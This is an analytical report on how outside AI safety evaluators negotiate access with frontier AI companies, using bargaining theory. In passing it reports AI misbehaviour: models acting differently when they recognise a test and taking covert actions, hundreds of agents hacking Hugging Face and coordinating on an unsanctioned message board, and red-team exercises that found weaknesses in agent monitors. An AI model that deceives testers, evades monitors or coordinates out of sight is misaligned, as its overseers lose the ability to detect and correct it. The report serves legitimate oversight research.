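# Bargaining power between outside AI evaluators and frontier AI companies, and what regulation could change

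## What outside evaluators do and what they need from AI companies

Frontier AI companies develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI are the best known. Outside evaluators are separate organisations that test these models or review how the companies manage risk. They focus mostly on severe harms, including help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, models that deceive the people running them, and AI systems that speed up AI research beyond anyone's control. The companies run such tests too, but outsiders have less of a stake in the results than a company that wants to release its model. Outside evaluators can judge only what the company lets them see, so almost every outside evaluation of an unreleased model starts with a negotiation.

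*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) surveyed the field as of December 2025. Participation in outside evaluation was voluntary and came mostly from a few developers, and most evaluators had the same access as ordinary users. The paper also defines terms that people use loosely. Evaluation means measuring or analysing a model or the organisation behind it, and verification means confirming whether a particular claim is true. A frontier AI audit does both, rigorously and with deep access to non-public information. Very little work so far meets that definition. METR, a research nonprofit that has tested more frontier models than most, declined to call its early tests of GPT-4 and Claude audits. *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* describes them as informal pilots or research collaborations.

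### Tests, reviews and investigations

A capability test measures what a model can do. In June 2026, METR ran OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol through a suite of software tasks (METR, 2026). METR uses the suite to estimate the longest task a model can finish unaided, measured by the hours a skilled person would need. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, has a comparable test for virology.

Alignment tests examine what a model tends to do, for instance whether it deceives its users or hides its actions. A model that recognises a test may behave better during it, a problem evaluators call evaluation awareness. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers edited the reasoning that OpenAI's o3 model writes out before it acts. When they removed passages in which o3 speculated about being in a test, its rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to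 24.2%. Without the removals, a test would have found little more than half of those covert actions. When the researchers inserted such passages, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%.

In a review of a company's own risk assessment, the company writes the argument and the outsider looks for flaws in it. Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 had a section on the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research and development. METR (2026) published a critique of that section in May, together with an updated version that anticipated Anthropic's revisions. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists evidence that includes a copy of the reviewed report containing five passages missing from the public text, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. Some of this evidence was carried over from an earlier review. This format takes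 little effort from either side, but the reviewer starts from the developer's case instead of building its own.

Incident investigations are the newest kind of work. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents (models that act on their own over many steps) hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two METR staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, worked on OpenAI's premises for a total of six days for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The investigation found that roughly 700 agents were responsible, according to Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026), rather than the one or two that people had thought. It also found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board.

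Some work fits none of these descriptions neatly. METR also lists two exercises, at Anthropic in March 2026 and at OpenAI that October, in which outsiders spent three weeks attacking the systems each company uses to monitor its own agents. They found new vulnerabilities in both exercises.

### Who the evaluators are

METR and SecureBio are nonprofits. METR takes no payment for risk assessments, though it accepts free model access and tokens, the units companies use to measure model use. For-profit firms also work in the field, including Faculty, which is the AI business of the consultancy Accenture, and Goodfire, which has a commercial platform for analysing the internals of models. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), the company offers all its outside assessors compensation, in money or in credits for using its models, though some decline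 it, and no payment depends on the result.

Academics and independent researchers mostly test models after release, through ordinary accounts. In March 2024 a group of them published an open letter asking for a safe harbour, meaning a promise not to sue or suspend researchers who test a model in good faith. According to 01net's *Lettera aperta per la ricerca e valutazione indipendente dell'AI*, the terms of service of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and others often prohibited such research, and a company could close a researcher's account with no formal route of appeal. Evaluators can test models with openly downloadable weights without the developer's involvement, as METR did with several from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

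Some outside evaluators are government institutes. In August 2024, the US AI Safety Institute signed memorandums of understanding with OpenAI and Anthropic for access to major new models before and after release, according to FedScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic enter AI agreements with US AI Safety Institute*. The institute is now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and its British counterpart is the AI Security Institute (AISI). The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026) brings together nine countries and the European Union to agree on methods.

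Brundage and colleagues want private bodies to do most auditing under public supervision. They argue that governments struggle to keep enough specialists and to keep up with the industry. They may well be right, but several of the co-authors work at METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, evaluators that would benefit from this arrangement.

### What an evaluator has to ask for

Most evaluators want access to a model before its release, because a later warning cannot change the decision to release it. The public version has filters and is trained to refuse dangerous requests, which can hide what the model is able to do, so evaluators also ask for a version with fewer safeguards. This is often a "helpful-only" model, which answers any request, harmful or not. They also ask for the reasoning traces (or chain of thought), the text a model writes on its way to an answer, because these help distinguish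 a model that cannot do a task from one that is holding back. For some questions they need the model's internals, meaning its weights (the numbers it learned in training) and its activations (the intermediate values it computes while handling an input). In the GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation, OpenAI supplied the final model, a "railfree" version and the raw reasoning traces, but METR's list of what it received includes no internals.

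To judge a company's practices, evaluators need access to documents and staff. For its review of Anthropic's 2025 pilot report on sabotage risk, METR had the unredacted report, an unredacted draft of an internal critique, written answers and interviews with key employees. Investigating an incident requires more access. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR says investigators need to run every model involved, read the complete transcripts, interview staff, and search the training data for earlier cases of the same behaviour. Ideally, they could also remove parts of the training data to see whether the behaviour goes away.

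Evaluators also need compute and time, and a shortage of either can spoil an evaluation. Running long tasks often enough to get stable statistics takes a lot of paid model use. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most model evaluations. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5 got about a week. That is enough time to run existing tests, but rarely enough to design new ones or repeat those that failed for technical reasons.

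Finally, evaluators need permission to publish. They usually sign a non-disclosure agreement before they see anything confidential, so without that permission they can't share their findings outside the company.

### From black-box to employee-level access

Charnock and colleagues divide access into three parts: access to the model, information about it, and time. They describe levels of increasingly deep access to the model. The table uses their levels up to white-box access and adds employee-level access, which their taxonomy does not include.

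| Access | What the evaluator gets | What the evaluator can find out | What stays out of reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| None before release | The public product, with its filters and usage limits | How the released product behaves | The model's full abilities; any danger in time to affect the release |
| Black-box | Inputs and outputs, sometimes with reasoning traces, helpful-only versions and filters switched off | Obvious dangerous abilities and weak safeguards | Whether a poor score reflects the model or the tester's prompts; most hidden triggers |
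| Grey-box | Probabilities behind each output, a partial view of internal states, further training on the evaluator's own data | Better estimates from fewer samples; abilities that safety training has suppressed | Behaviour that appears only when a tester alters the internals |
| White-box | Full activations and gradients, unrestricted forms of further training, direct tests of the filters | Hidden behaviour; internal signs of deception or of recognising a test | How the company uses the model, and whether staff follow its safety rules |
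| Employee-level | Internal systems, documents and staff, much as the company's own risk team has them | Whether the company's account of its practices is true | Whatever the company has kept off limits |

Strictly defined, black-box access covers only a model's inputs and outputs. Charnock and colleagues also include access to reasoning traces and helpful-only models, because the evaluator still sees only the text a model produces. Two evaluators who both report "black-box access" may therefore have had very different levels of access.

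Grey-box access makes it easier to measure how often a model gives rare dangerous answers. Suppose a model gives one particular dangerous answer once in 10,000 attempts. An evaluator who can only sample needs 10,000 attempts on average to see it once, and about 30,000 attempts without seeing it to say with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in 10,000. An evaluator with access to log-probabilities, which show how likely the model is to produce each next piece of text, can compute the chance of that answer directly. Further training on the evaluator's data (fine-tuning) can bring back abilities that safety training has hidden, and so gives a better idea of what a determined attacker could extract.

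The case for white-box access rests largely on evaluation awareness. Apollo Research cites Anthropic's analysis of Mythos Preview, in which the model's reasoning traces showed awareness of being tested in 0.8% of cases. Tools that read the model's activations found unspoken awareness in 6.5%. If the tools were accurate, an evaluator with only the traces would have missed most of this awareness. Apollo Research has an interest in wider access for evaluators, but the figures come from Anthropic, which has reasons to keep its models' internals private.

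Strength in one part of access does not make up for weakness in another. An evaluator who has read every document about the training data may still miss a hidden trigger planted in the weights, and one with full access to the model's internals but only three days can make little use of it. Charnock and colleagues therefore combine the three parts into access levels. Level 1 is black-box access with minimal information, for minor updates and low-risk models. Level 2 adds grey-box access and substantial information, for large jumps in capability. Level 3 is white-box access with comprehensive information, for cases where the release decision depends on the result. They match these levels to three phrases in the EU code ("best practice", "the state of the art" and "more innovative"), though this is their own interpretation of a text they concede can be read in other ways. All three levels assume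 at least 20 business days, so the week allowed for Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell short even of Level 1. In January 2026 they knew of no outside evaluator that had tried white-box access on a closed model.

Employee-level access lets evaluators examine the organisation as well as the model. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reported that in October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR employees company hardware, office space and internal access roughly equal to that of its risk assessment teams. They could not access customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture. Without the architecture, an embedded evaluator, one who works inside the company for a period, can know a great deal about the firm and still lack technical details relevant to a white-box test.

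### What the company gets in return

Outside evaluators give companies technical findings they can use. Brundage and colleagues note that AISI and CAISI found safety problems before some releases, and that developers then fixed them. When OpenAI was preparing gpt-oss, a model with downloadable weights, it asked outsiders to review its method for estimating how dangerous the model could become if someone retrained it for harm. OpenAI changed the final procedure in response and gave reasons for the recommendations it turned down.

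AI companies also gain credibility from outside evaluation. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, says the benefits of third-party assessment are confidence in safety claims, independent methods and extra expertise. Brundage and colleagues add commercial benefits: trust among business customers, an advantage in government procurement, evidence to use in court, and data that insurers need before they will cover AI risks. Outside testing also helps companies keep commitments they have already made. The EU code provides for external evaluation, as do the Frontier AI Safety Commitments that companies accepted in 2024.

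An evaluator's findings are useful to the company even if nobody else hears of them. But the evaluation's credibility depends on outsiders believing that the evaluator could have published a bad result, so a company that restricts publication too tightly gets less value from the evaluation.

### The four matters under negotiation

Outside evaluators need access to models, and AI companies decide who may test which model and when. The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites experts who consider that control alone a threat to evaluators' independence.

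Depth of access covers the level of access evaluators have to the model, the documents and staff they can consult, and the time they are given. Companies and evaluators have a conflict of interest over depth, because the details a company most wants to protect from competitors can be the ones an evaluator needs to judge a risk.

The main distinction in publication terms is between approval rights and redaction rights. An approval right lets the company block an evaluator's report entirely, while a redaction right lets it only remove specified information. Contract excerpts that OpenAI released in November 2025 include an approval right, requiring evaluators to submit publications for "review and approval in writing". Anthropic's 2026 arrangement with METR gives Anthropic only a redaction right, and METR may publicly question a redaction without revealing the redacted information. Evaluators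 want a general right to disclose such limits, so that readers know what the company refused or removed and how much that weakens the conclusions. METR's Hugging Face report opens with a disclosure of this kind, stating that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions except where the text notes otherwise.

The difference between a right to redact confidential information and a right of approval depends on how the contract defines confidential information. In OpenAI's contract excerpts, the definition included the outputs of unreleased models and the evaluator's own work product. A company that could redact everything covered by such a broad definition would have little need for a right of approval.

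Continuation is whether the evaluator also gets access to the next model. In 2023, METR tested GPT-4 and an early Claude model under non-disclosure agreements, with no right to share its findings outside the companies. *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators*, a 2024 blog post, said that METR seemed to have had no special access since the first half of 2023. METR's own list of evaluations is consistent with this, as it has no entries between March 2023 and its August 2024 evaluation of GPT-4o.

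## Why evaluators have had little leverage

When an AI company and an outside evaluator fail to agree, the company loses some credibility but can usually release its model anyway. The evaluator has nothing to test, so it loses the whole project. Basic bargaining theory shows how much this difference matters and why a law requiring outside review might not remove it.

### How outside options divide the gains

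Two parties bargain because they can create more value together than apart. Each has an outside option, which is what it gets if the negotiation fails. The surplus is the total value of a deal minus both outside options. In John Nash's 1950 bargaining solution, each party gets its outside option plus half the surplus, provided the two can transfer value freely and differ only in their outside options.

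Suppose an outside review of a new model is worth a total of 10 to the company and the evaluator, and the evaluator gets 0 without a deal. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones. The company's share would be credibility and early warning of faults. The evaluator's share is mostly freedom to examine what it chooses and publish what it finds, so a small share means a short test, narrow access and heavy redaction.

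If review is voluntary, the company can release the model without the evaluator and get 6, while the evaluator gets 0. A deal is worth 10 in total, so the surplus is 10 − 6 − 0 = 4. The two sides split this surplus equally, so the company ends up with 6 + 2 = 8 and the evaluator with 0 + 2 = 2.

Now suppose a law forbids release without an outside review, and only one evaluator can do the work. The company's outside option falls from 6 to 0, the surplus rises to 10, and each side gets 5.

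The evaluator loses this gain if a lenient rival offers to do the review. The rival asks for little and publishes less, so using it would leave the company with 9. The surplus from dealing with the stricter evaluator falls to 1, so the company gets 9.5 and the evaluator gets 0.5. If the rival's review satisfies the law, the split is the same with or without the law, because the rival is the company's best alternative either way.

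A regulator can remove that alternative by assigning the evaluator. The company must then bargain with that evaluator or leave the model unreleased, so its outside option is 0 again and each side gets 5.

| Situation | Company's outside option | Nash split (company, evaluator) | Split if the outside option only sets a floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary review | 6 | 8 and 2 | 6 and 4 |
| Mandatory review, one evaluator | 0 | 5 and 5 | 5 and 5 |
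| Lenient rival available, with or without the law | 9 | 9.5 and 0.5 | 9 and 1 |
| Mandatory review, regulator assigns the evaluator | 0 | 5 and 5 | 5 and 5 |

The last column uses a different account of bargaining. *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling*, by Ken Binmore, Ariel Rubinstein and Asher Wolinsky (1986), treats bargaining as a series of offers and counter-offers in which delay hurts both sides. A party's threat to walk away is then credible only if leaving would make it better off than staying. Some outside options therefore only set a minimum for a party's share. Two equally patient parties would otherwise get 5 each of the 10, so a company that can get 6 elsewhere must receive 6, and the evaluator keeps 4. With a lenient rival, the company must receive 9, and the evaluator keeps 1.

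Which account fits depends on how talks end. If they may collapse for reasons neither side controls, such as a competitor's launch that forces an early release, the company's outside option counts in full. If the company can leave whenever it likes, the option is closer to a floor on what it gets. The mandate matters less in that case, because it raises the evaluator's share from 4 to 5 rather than from 2 to 5. The lenient rival greatly reduces the evaluator's share on both accounts.

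On both accounts, a strict evaluator does worse when review is mandatory and a lenient rival exists than when review is voluntary and there is no such rival. A mandate could also help create that rival, because guaranteed demand gives new firms a reason to enter the market.

### Only the company can open the door

Only the company that developed an unreleased model with private weights can give an evaluator access to it. In *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) say this lets frontier companies largely control what gets tested, who tests it, who pays, what the public sees and how people interpret the results. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues work for organisations that evaluate AI or promote independent evaluation, so they have a stake in changing this. Still, most of the control they describe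 follows directly from the companies holding the models.

Working without the company's permission is also risky. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently* (2026) cites earlier research on evaluators who lost access or faced legal threats after probing models.

A mandate tied to public release would give the evaluator less leverage than the simple example suggests if the company could keep using the model internally, because the company would still have more than 0 without a deal. If internal use were worth 3, the Nash split under a mandate would give the company 6.5 and the evaluator 3.5, instead of 5 each. Such a mandate would also come too late to prevent harm before release. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, argued after the Hugging Face hack that a misaligned model could already cause harm during training or internal tests, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't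 keep up*.

### Few companies and many models

An evaluator of frontier models has perhaps five companies it could work with, whereas an accounting firm that loses a client usually has plenty of others. Losing one of those companies may mean losing access to the most capable model in the world. Brundage and colleagues define frontier AI as systems no more than a year behind the state of the art. On that definition, an evaluator cannot make up for lost access by turning to weaker developers, because their models are not the ones it most needs to test.

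Companies may tie evaluators even more closely to a single developer. In October 2026, The Indian Express carried a Reuters report that one measure under discussion would prevent leaks of trade secrets by barring evaluators embedded at one lab from working at another at the same time. An evaluator with a small staff might then have to stop examining one company's model to examine another's, and would have few alternatives if the arrangement broke down.

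Evaluators also have to win access again for each new model. The company can decline to invite a critic next time without breaking a contract or giving a reason. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that because access is voluntary, "you have to stay on their good side". He attributed short testing windows, limited access and expensive benchmarks to the same problem. Some evaluators had only days to test where they used to have weeks, and they often shared a single usage-capped connection to the model with other testers.

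The prospect of future reviews can also affect what an evaluator reports. Suppose the evaluator in the example gets 2 from each review and expects to review four more models from the same company. Future access is then worth 8. If a harsh report carries a 50% chance of exclusion, publishing it lowers the expected value of that access by 4, twice what the evaluator gets from the current review. This risk can affect the report even if the company never makes a threat, as long as the evaluator thinks exclusion is possible.

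Better terms for the evaluator can make this problem worse. Suppose a law raises the evaluator's share of each review to 5 but leaves the company free to hire a different evaluator for the next model. Four future reviews are then worth 20, and the same 50% risk of losing them is an expected loss of 10. The evaluator has more freedom in each review but risks more by using it. A right to fixed or renewable appointments would address this problem, but a duty on companies to have some outside evaluator would not.

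Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI who runs the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, described the same pressure to Reuters. She said evaluators know "explicitly or implicitly" that they give something up for privileged access. Chowdhury also co-wrote the paper by Kalkar and colleagues, so the two accounts are not independent. METR and Redwood Research have acknowledged that concern about deterring developers influenced how they wrote up the Hugging Face investigation, though they stood by their findings.

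In the discussion below *Model access for third-parties*, a mid-2026 online post, one participant thought METR had good reason to keep quiet about any special access it had, because other organisations would otherwise badger the companies for the same thing, and evaluators were relying on the companies' goodwill. Another replied that evaluators were now making the companies' arguments for them, and that a company can refuse or ignore a request with almost no consequences. The objection seems right about bargaining, since an evaluator that hides what a company has refused gives up one of the few facts it could use to press for more.

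An evaluator can also get better terms by working with the same company repeatedly. Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it has worked with before control their methods, conclusions and publications, while it keeps a right to approve reports by new firms. But the company judges an evaluator's track record, and it may value accuracy or being easy to work with.

### Evaluators can undercut one another

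Even a careful rival evaluator can weaken a strict one's bargaining position by accepting slightly worse terms. Suppose review is voluntary and the company could get 8 from a deal with evaluator B. In talks with evaluator A, the company's outside option then rises from 6 to 8, so the Nash split gives the company 9 and A 1. If the company takes that offer back to B, it gets 9.5 from B, and then 9.75 from A. The bidding stops only when it reaches terms that both evaluators would refuse.

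On the floor account, the rounds stop immediately. Each evaluator would start by giving the company 6, and A only has to match B's offer of 6. Competition then hurts A only if B deliberately undercuts it. A new firm that needs its first client seems more likely to do that than an established nonprofit competing with another that has similar aims.

The agreements that OpenAI signed on 16 November 2026 have different terms. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Apollo Research will publish two reports, METR will set its own priorities within one selected training run, and Goodfire will work mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. These differences may simply reflect different kinds of work. Separate negotiations make it possible for OpenAI to use one evaluator's offer to press another, but there is no public evidence that it did so.

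Competition would do less harm if customers and governments could tell a strict review from a lenient one, but they currently have little information to judge by. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently* cites surveys that found auditors lacked shared standards, tools and protections. When two companies each announce an independent evaluation, a buyer may not know that one evaluator read internal documents for months and the other spent a week with the public product. A company then gets much the same credit for either kind of review, so it has little reason to accept the stricter one.

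### What a company can use instead

A company can most easily replace outside evaluators with its own staff, who already have the model, the documents and the computing power, and don't need to negotiate a confidentiality agreement. Charnock and colleagues note that wider outside access could strain a company's internal capacity, so even an evaluator who charges nothing uses some of the company's resources. But internal tests are less credible. Brundage and colleagues point to groupthink, and to pressure on safety teams to narrow their work or approve a model early to meet a deadline.

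A consultancy can offer more of that credibility. On 18 September 2026, Anthropic announced in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* that Accenture, through Faculty, would test Anthropic's models and safeguards from inside the company. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in capacity for this kind of testing over five years. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, Anthropic will pay Accenture directly, although it thinks the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources.

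Accenture is in some ways less dependent than a specialist nonprofit, because it has many other clients and could survive losing this work. But a harsh report might endanger its other business with Anthropic. Anthropic has described a separate partnership in which both companies invest in a centre inside Accenture that designs products around Claude. On the day the evaluation was announced, more than 100 researchers signed a letter saying that evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with frontier AI companies, a condition Accenture appears not to meet.

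None of this shows that Faculty will be lenient. Its work had barely begun, and its chief executive, Marc Warner, told Reuters that evaluators are useful only if people can trust their reports. The deal is also non-exclusive, according to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*, and Anthropic expects AI companies to use several evaluators at once. But Faculty's presence weakens the bargaining position of any other evaluator, because Anthropic can now keep a promise to embed outsiders even if talks with that evaluator fail.

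Companies could also test each other's models, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in August 2025. Mezha's *OpenAI та Anthropic провели взаємну оцінку безпеки своїх моделей ШІ* recounts the published results. Anthropic found that OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini behaved much like its own models, but GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 raised concerns. OpenAI found that Claude models often declined to answer when they might be wrong. That same month, Anthropic blocked OpenAI's access to its tools over a possible breach of its terms of use, which shows that even a well-resourced rival can lose access.

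In September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* reported talks on a more formal arrangement. According to AzerNEWS's *OpenAI said to have been nearing AI deal with Anthropic*, each company would have tested the other's commercially available models through the ordinary API and promised not to retain the other's data. The arrangement would have excluded unreleased models, so it could have replaced some testing after release but not a pre-deployment evaluation.

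It is unclear what became of the talks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* (Ehsan, 2026) relays a podcast's claim that the companies abandoned the deal for unknown reasons, which is thin evidence. Ehsan suggests two obstacles. The tester could use the outputs of its rival's model to train a cheaper imitation, and the tester's written warnings could become evidence in court if the rival released the model anyway.

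A rival lab has one advantage over an independent evaluator, which is that it can withhold access to its own models if another company excludes it. Each company has something the other wants, so neither depends entirely on goodwill. This might also encourage them to go easy on each other, since each would know that the other would be evaluating its models next.

### Where evaluators do have leverage

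Evaluators' strongest asset is their reputation, because a company cannot give its own review the credibility of an independent one. In the example, the lenient rival was worth 9 to the company because its approval impressed people almost as much as a strict evaluator's would. If customers and governments trusted the lenient rival less, so that it was worth only 6 to the company, the strict evaluator's share would rise from 0.5 back to 2.

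An evaluator can therefore refuse to lend its name to a review on poor terms. Refusing is harder if the evaluator cares about the danger itself. Suppose it counts an untested release as a loss of 2 rather than as 0. The surplus under voluntary review becomes 10 − 6 + 2 = 6, and the company gets 9 while the evaluator gets 1. Concern for the public makes the evaluator more willing to accept bad terms, because it thinks a restricted test is better than none. It might be less willing if it also counted the harm that a weak review does by reassuring people.

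Skill gives evaluators some leverage too. Kalkar and colleagues describe the pool of qualified evaluators as small, which should make each of them harder to replace. Mowshowitz writes that OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. He also thinks Goodfire's assessment looks much like contract work for OpenAI. Scarce skill can get an evaluator access without giving it much freedom to publish. The pool also overlaps heavily with the companies' own staff and shares friends, employers and ideas about risk with them, which may make evaluators less willing to offend the companies.

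Evaluators can test models after release without an invitation. If such testing were worth 2 to the evaluator, its share under voluntary review would rise from 2 to 3 and the company's would fall to 7. On the floor account, the shares would not change, because the evaluator already gets 4. If a lenient rival were also available, the company's and the strict evaluator's outside options would add up to 11, more than the deal is worth, so the strict evaluator would walk away and the company would use the rival.

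This option loses value as the gap between public and internal models grows. *Model access for third-parties* observed that in late June 2026 the most powerful internal models were unavailable to the public at any price, and guessed that public models would lag the best internal ones by three to six months. In the discussion, a researcher also reported that cybersecurity safeguards on a released model had become a huge obstacle to studying how to control AI systems.

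Independent funding lets an evaluator pay its staff without relying on AI companies, but it cannot buy access to an unreleased model. Anthropic said in September 2026 that METR might take part in embedded evaluation with its own funds. According to The Straits Times, critics including the former White House adviser David Sacks still question METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. Independent funding can also pay for better tests, which are becoming expensive. EquiStamp, an evaluation company, told Axios that one unpublished software vulnerability for a harder cybersecurity benchmark could cost $50,000 to $100,000.

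Public alarm after an incident can shift the balance faster than any of these, because it makes release without review less attractive. If alarm cut the value of releasing without review from 6 to 4, the Nash split would move from 8 and 2 to 7 and 3. Two METR and Redwood projects at OpenAI in the summer of 2026 are at least consistent with this. For a review of OpenAI's monitoring system that began on 21 July, they agreed to publish only a broad summary of a 61-page report and could not independently disclose redactions, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. But in their report on the Hugging Face hack, they could tell readers about OpenAI's redactions. The monitoring report, however, described ways to evade OpenAI's safeguards, which is a reason for secrecy whether or not the public is alarmed.

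By November, OpenAI had signed its four agreements, in the same period that California sued it over the Hugging Face hack and other incidents. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* concludes that political pressure forced the company to act. OpenAI said the assessments supported its commitments under the White House Accord, a voluntary safety pledge that AI companies had signed in September. Mowshowitz, however, credits OpenAI with acting when nobody was forcing it to. No law required these agreements, but outside review had become harder to refuse than it was in the spring. That pressure could ease once attention moves elsewhere, so evaluators gain most if they secure lasting terms while people are still alarmed.

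## The companies' case for setting the terms themselves

AI companies control outside evaluation partly because nobody can force them to give up that control, but they also have legitimate reasons to keep it. An evaluator with deep access could leak the company's most valuable secrets, and a careless report could show attackers how to misuse a model. The company knows its own systems best and would lose the most from a leak. On this view, it should decide case by case who gets access and what they may publish.

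### What the industry proposes

The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) describes how the Forum's member companies use outside assessors. The Forum holds that outside work can complement a company's internal safety processes but not replace them. Companies bring assessors in "at the times and depths most likely to produce meaningful test signals". Assessors who check the company's own work may repeat its tests, review their design, or examine the reasoning from the results to a decision to release.

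The Forum suggests that a model far from any dangerous threshold may need only a targeted check, and that one close to a threshold might also benefit from independent methods. This is a sensible way to use scarce reviewers, but the company normally decides how close a model is, using its own tests. If those tests underestimate how close it is, the model gets the lighter review just when an outside check would be most useful. The Forum recommends repeating tests that put a model narrowly below a threshold, but this doesn't help if the tests wrongly put it far below.

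The Forum also wants assessors to receive only the minimum information necessary. Yet it concedes that documentation shows how a safeguard is meant to work, not how it works in operation. An evaluator who has to justify each request in advance may never learn which operational records to ask for.

OpenAI made a more detailed proposal on 22 September 2026, in *Priorities and principles for effective third party assessments*. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, explains that much of it rests on safety cases. A safety case is a structured argument that the company is managing the risks of some activity adequately, and it has to state its assumptions and the risks that remain. The proposal has four priority areas, which Punto Informatico's *OpenAI permetterà la valutazione dei modelli a terze parti* also lists:

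- **Safety cases** for training, evaluation, internal use and release. Assessors would check the evidence, whether staff kept to the stated conditions, and whether training rewards deception or getting around restrictions.
- **Safeguards.** With grey-box access, assessors would try to defeat protections against cyber and biological misuse. They would also test how agents behave around access controls and sandboxes, which are isolated environments meant to contain them.
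- **Dangerous capabilities** in chemistry, biology, cybersecurity and self-improvement.
- **Serious incidents** in which a model acted against its developer's intentions.

OpenAI's seven principles include agreeing on clearly defined assessments in advance, using transparent methods, choosing competent and independent assessors, and publishing responsibly. Under these principles, access should be proportionate and respect legal, security and intellectual property constraints. Companies would have time to fix problems before publication and could request redactions.

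The programme is broad, and OpenAI says assessors should "reach their own conclusions". But the company writes the safety case and must agree to the assessment's scope. An assessor could therefore be free to judge the safety case but unable to investigate a danger it omits.

The September principles would give companies less control over publication than the contracts OpenAI released in November 2025, which required its written approval. OpenAI said this approval was meant to protect confidential information and ensure factual accuracy. Confidentiality can justify redactions, and accuracy justifies showing the company a draft and considering its corrections. A company that still disagrees can publish a reply.

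### Theft of models and trade secrets

Anyone who copies a model's weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards, and the developer can't get the copy back. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) examines how evaluators' access could create this and other security risks. The researchers work with RUSI, a British defence and security think tank, and drew on three workshops and the views of 39 experts, including staff of AI companies and evaluators. Google supported the study.

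The study rates each kind of access for each kind of risk. A high rating means the access is a main route for an attack that would otherwise be much harder. For theft of the model, reading its internals rates high. Querying it rates medium, because an attacker can train an imitation on the answers. Altering the internals carries the highest risk overall, since an attacker who took over an evaluator's account could plant a hidden trigger or remove safeguards. Access to training data rates high for the risk that a rival reconstructs the company's methods.

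Some of the study's examples are real losses. In February 2023, Meta gave approved outside researchers its LLaMA model, and the full weights ended up on BitTorrent, a file-sharing network. US prosecutors have charged a former Google employee with stealing trade secrets about the company's AI data centres. None of the examples involves an evaluator embedded in an AI company, but companies disclose few incidents, so this is only weak evidence that embedding is safe. Hurel and colleagues call their ratings indicative and some of the threats hypothetical.

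They also propose controls for each risk. The table lists a selection and combines their separate entries for jailbreaks (ways of getting past a model's safeguards) and weaponisation under dangerous findings.

| Risk | Technical controls | Procedures | Contract terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of the model | Secure enclaves; systems that block exports | Screening of staff; session logs | Duty to destroy data afterwards |
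| Reconstruction of training methods | Separate compartments for sensitive systems | Need-to-know approval; review of query patterns | Ban on saving outputs to train a copy; non-compete clauses |
| Dangerous findings | Tiers of access; isolated fine-tuning | Vetting; coordinated disclosure | Deadline for telling the developer; safe harbour |
| Accidental exposure | Tools that detect data leaving the system | Security training | Duty to report incidents |
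| Stolen logins | Hardware security keys | Monitoring for unusual activity | Security assessment before access |
| Access that outlasts the project | Logins that expire automatically | Regular checks of who has access | Fixed end date |

A secure enclave is a protected computing environment where evaluators can analyse the weights without taking a copy away. Meta's researchers held copies of LLaMA, but an evaluator needs only the results of the analysis. Secure rooms and enclaves therefore address most of the concern about theft of weights, though an enclave can have flaws and an attacker may recruit an evaluator. The risk of theft doesn't justify giving the company approval over the final report, because the report need not contain any weights.

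Ordinary customers can also collect a model's answers by querying it, but evaluators often get more, including raw reasoning traces, which are valuable to imitators. An entry in OpenAI's *Research and releases* describes a campaign to extract protected model reasoning. But a company can log and cap queries from a few known evaluators far more easily than queries from the public, so the risk of copying is a reason to monitor evaluators rather than refuse them access.

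Trade secrets are harder to protect, because an evaluator can remember how a company trains its models without copying a file, and logs record only what someone opened. Vetting and confidentiality agreements reduce the risk, and a company can redact technical details from the report. The report can usually still state its conclusion, for example that training rewarded deception, without revealing the whole training recipe. Sometimes the secret is the finding, as when one unusual technique caused the deception. Redaction then withholds important information from readers, but requiring the company's approval for the whole report would still go too far. Apollo Research's November 2026 terms with OpenAI, which Mowshowitz quotes, permit redaction of confidential information but not simply because a finding is unfavourable.

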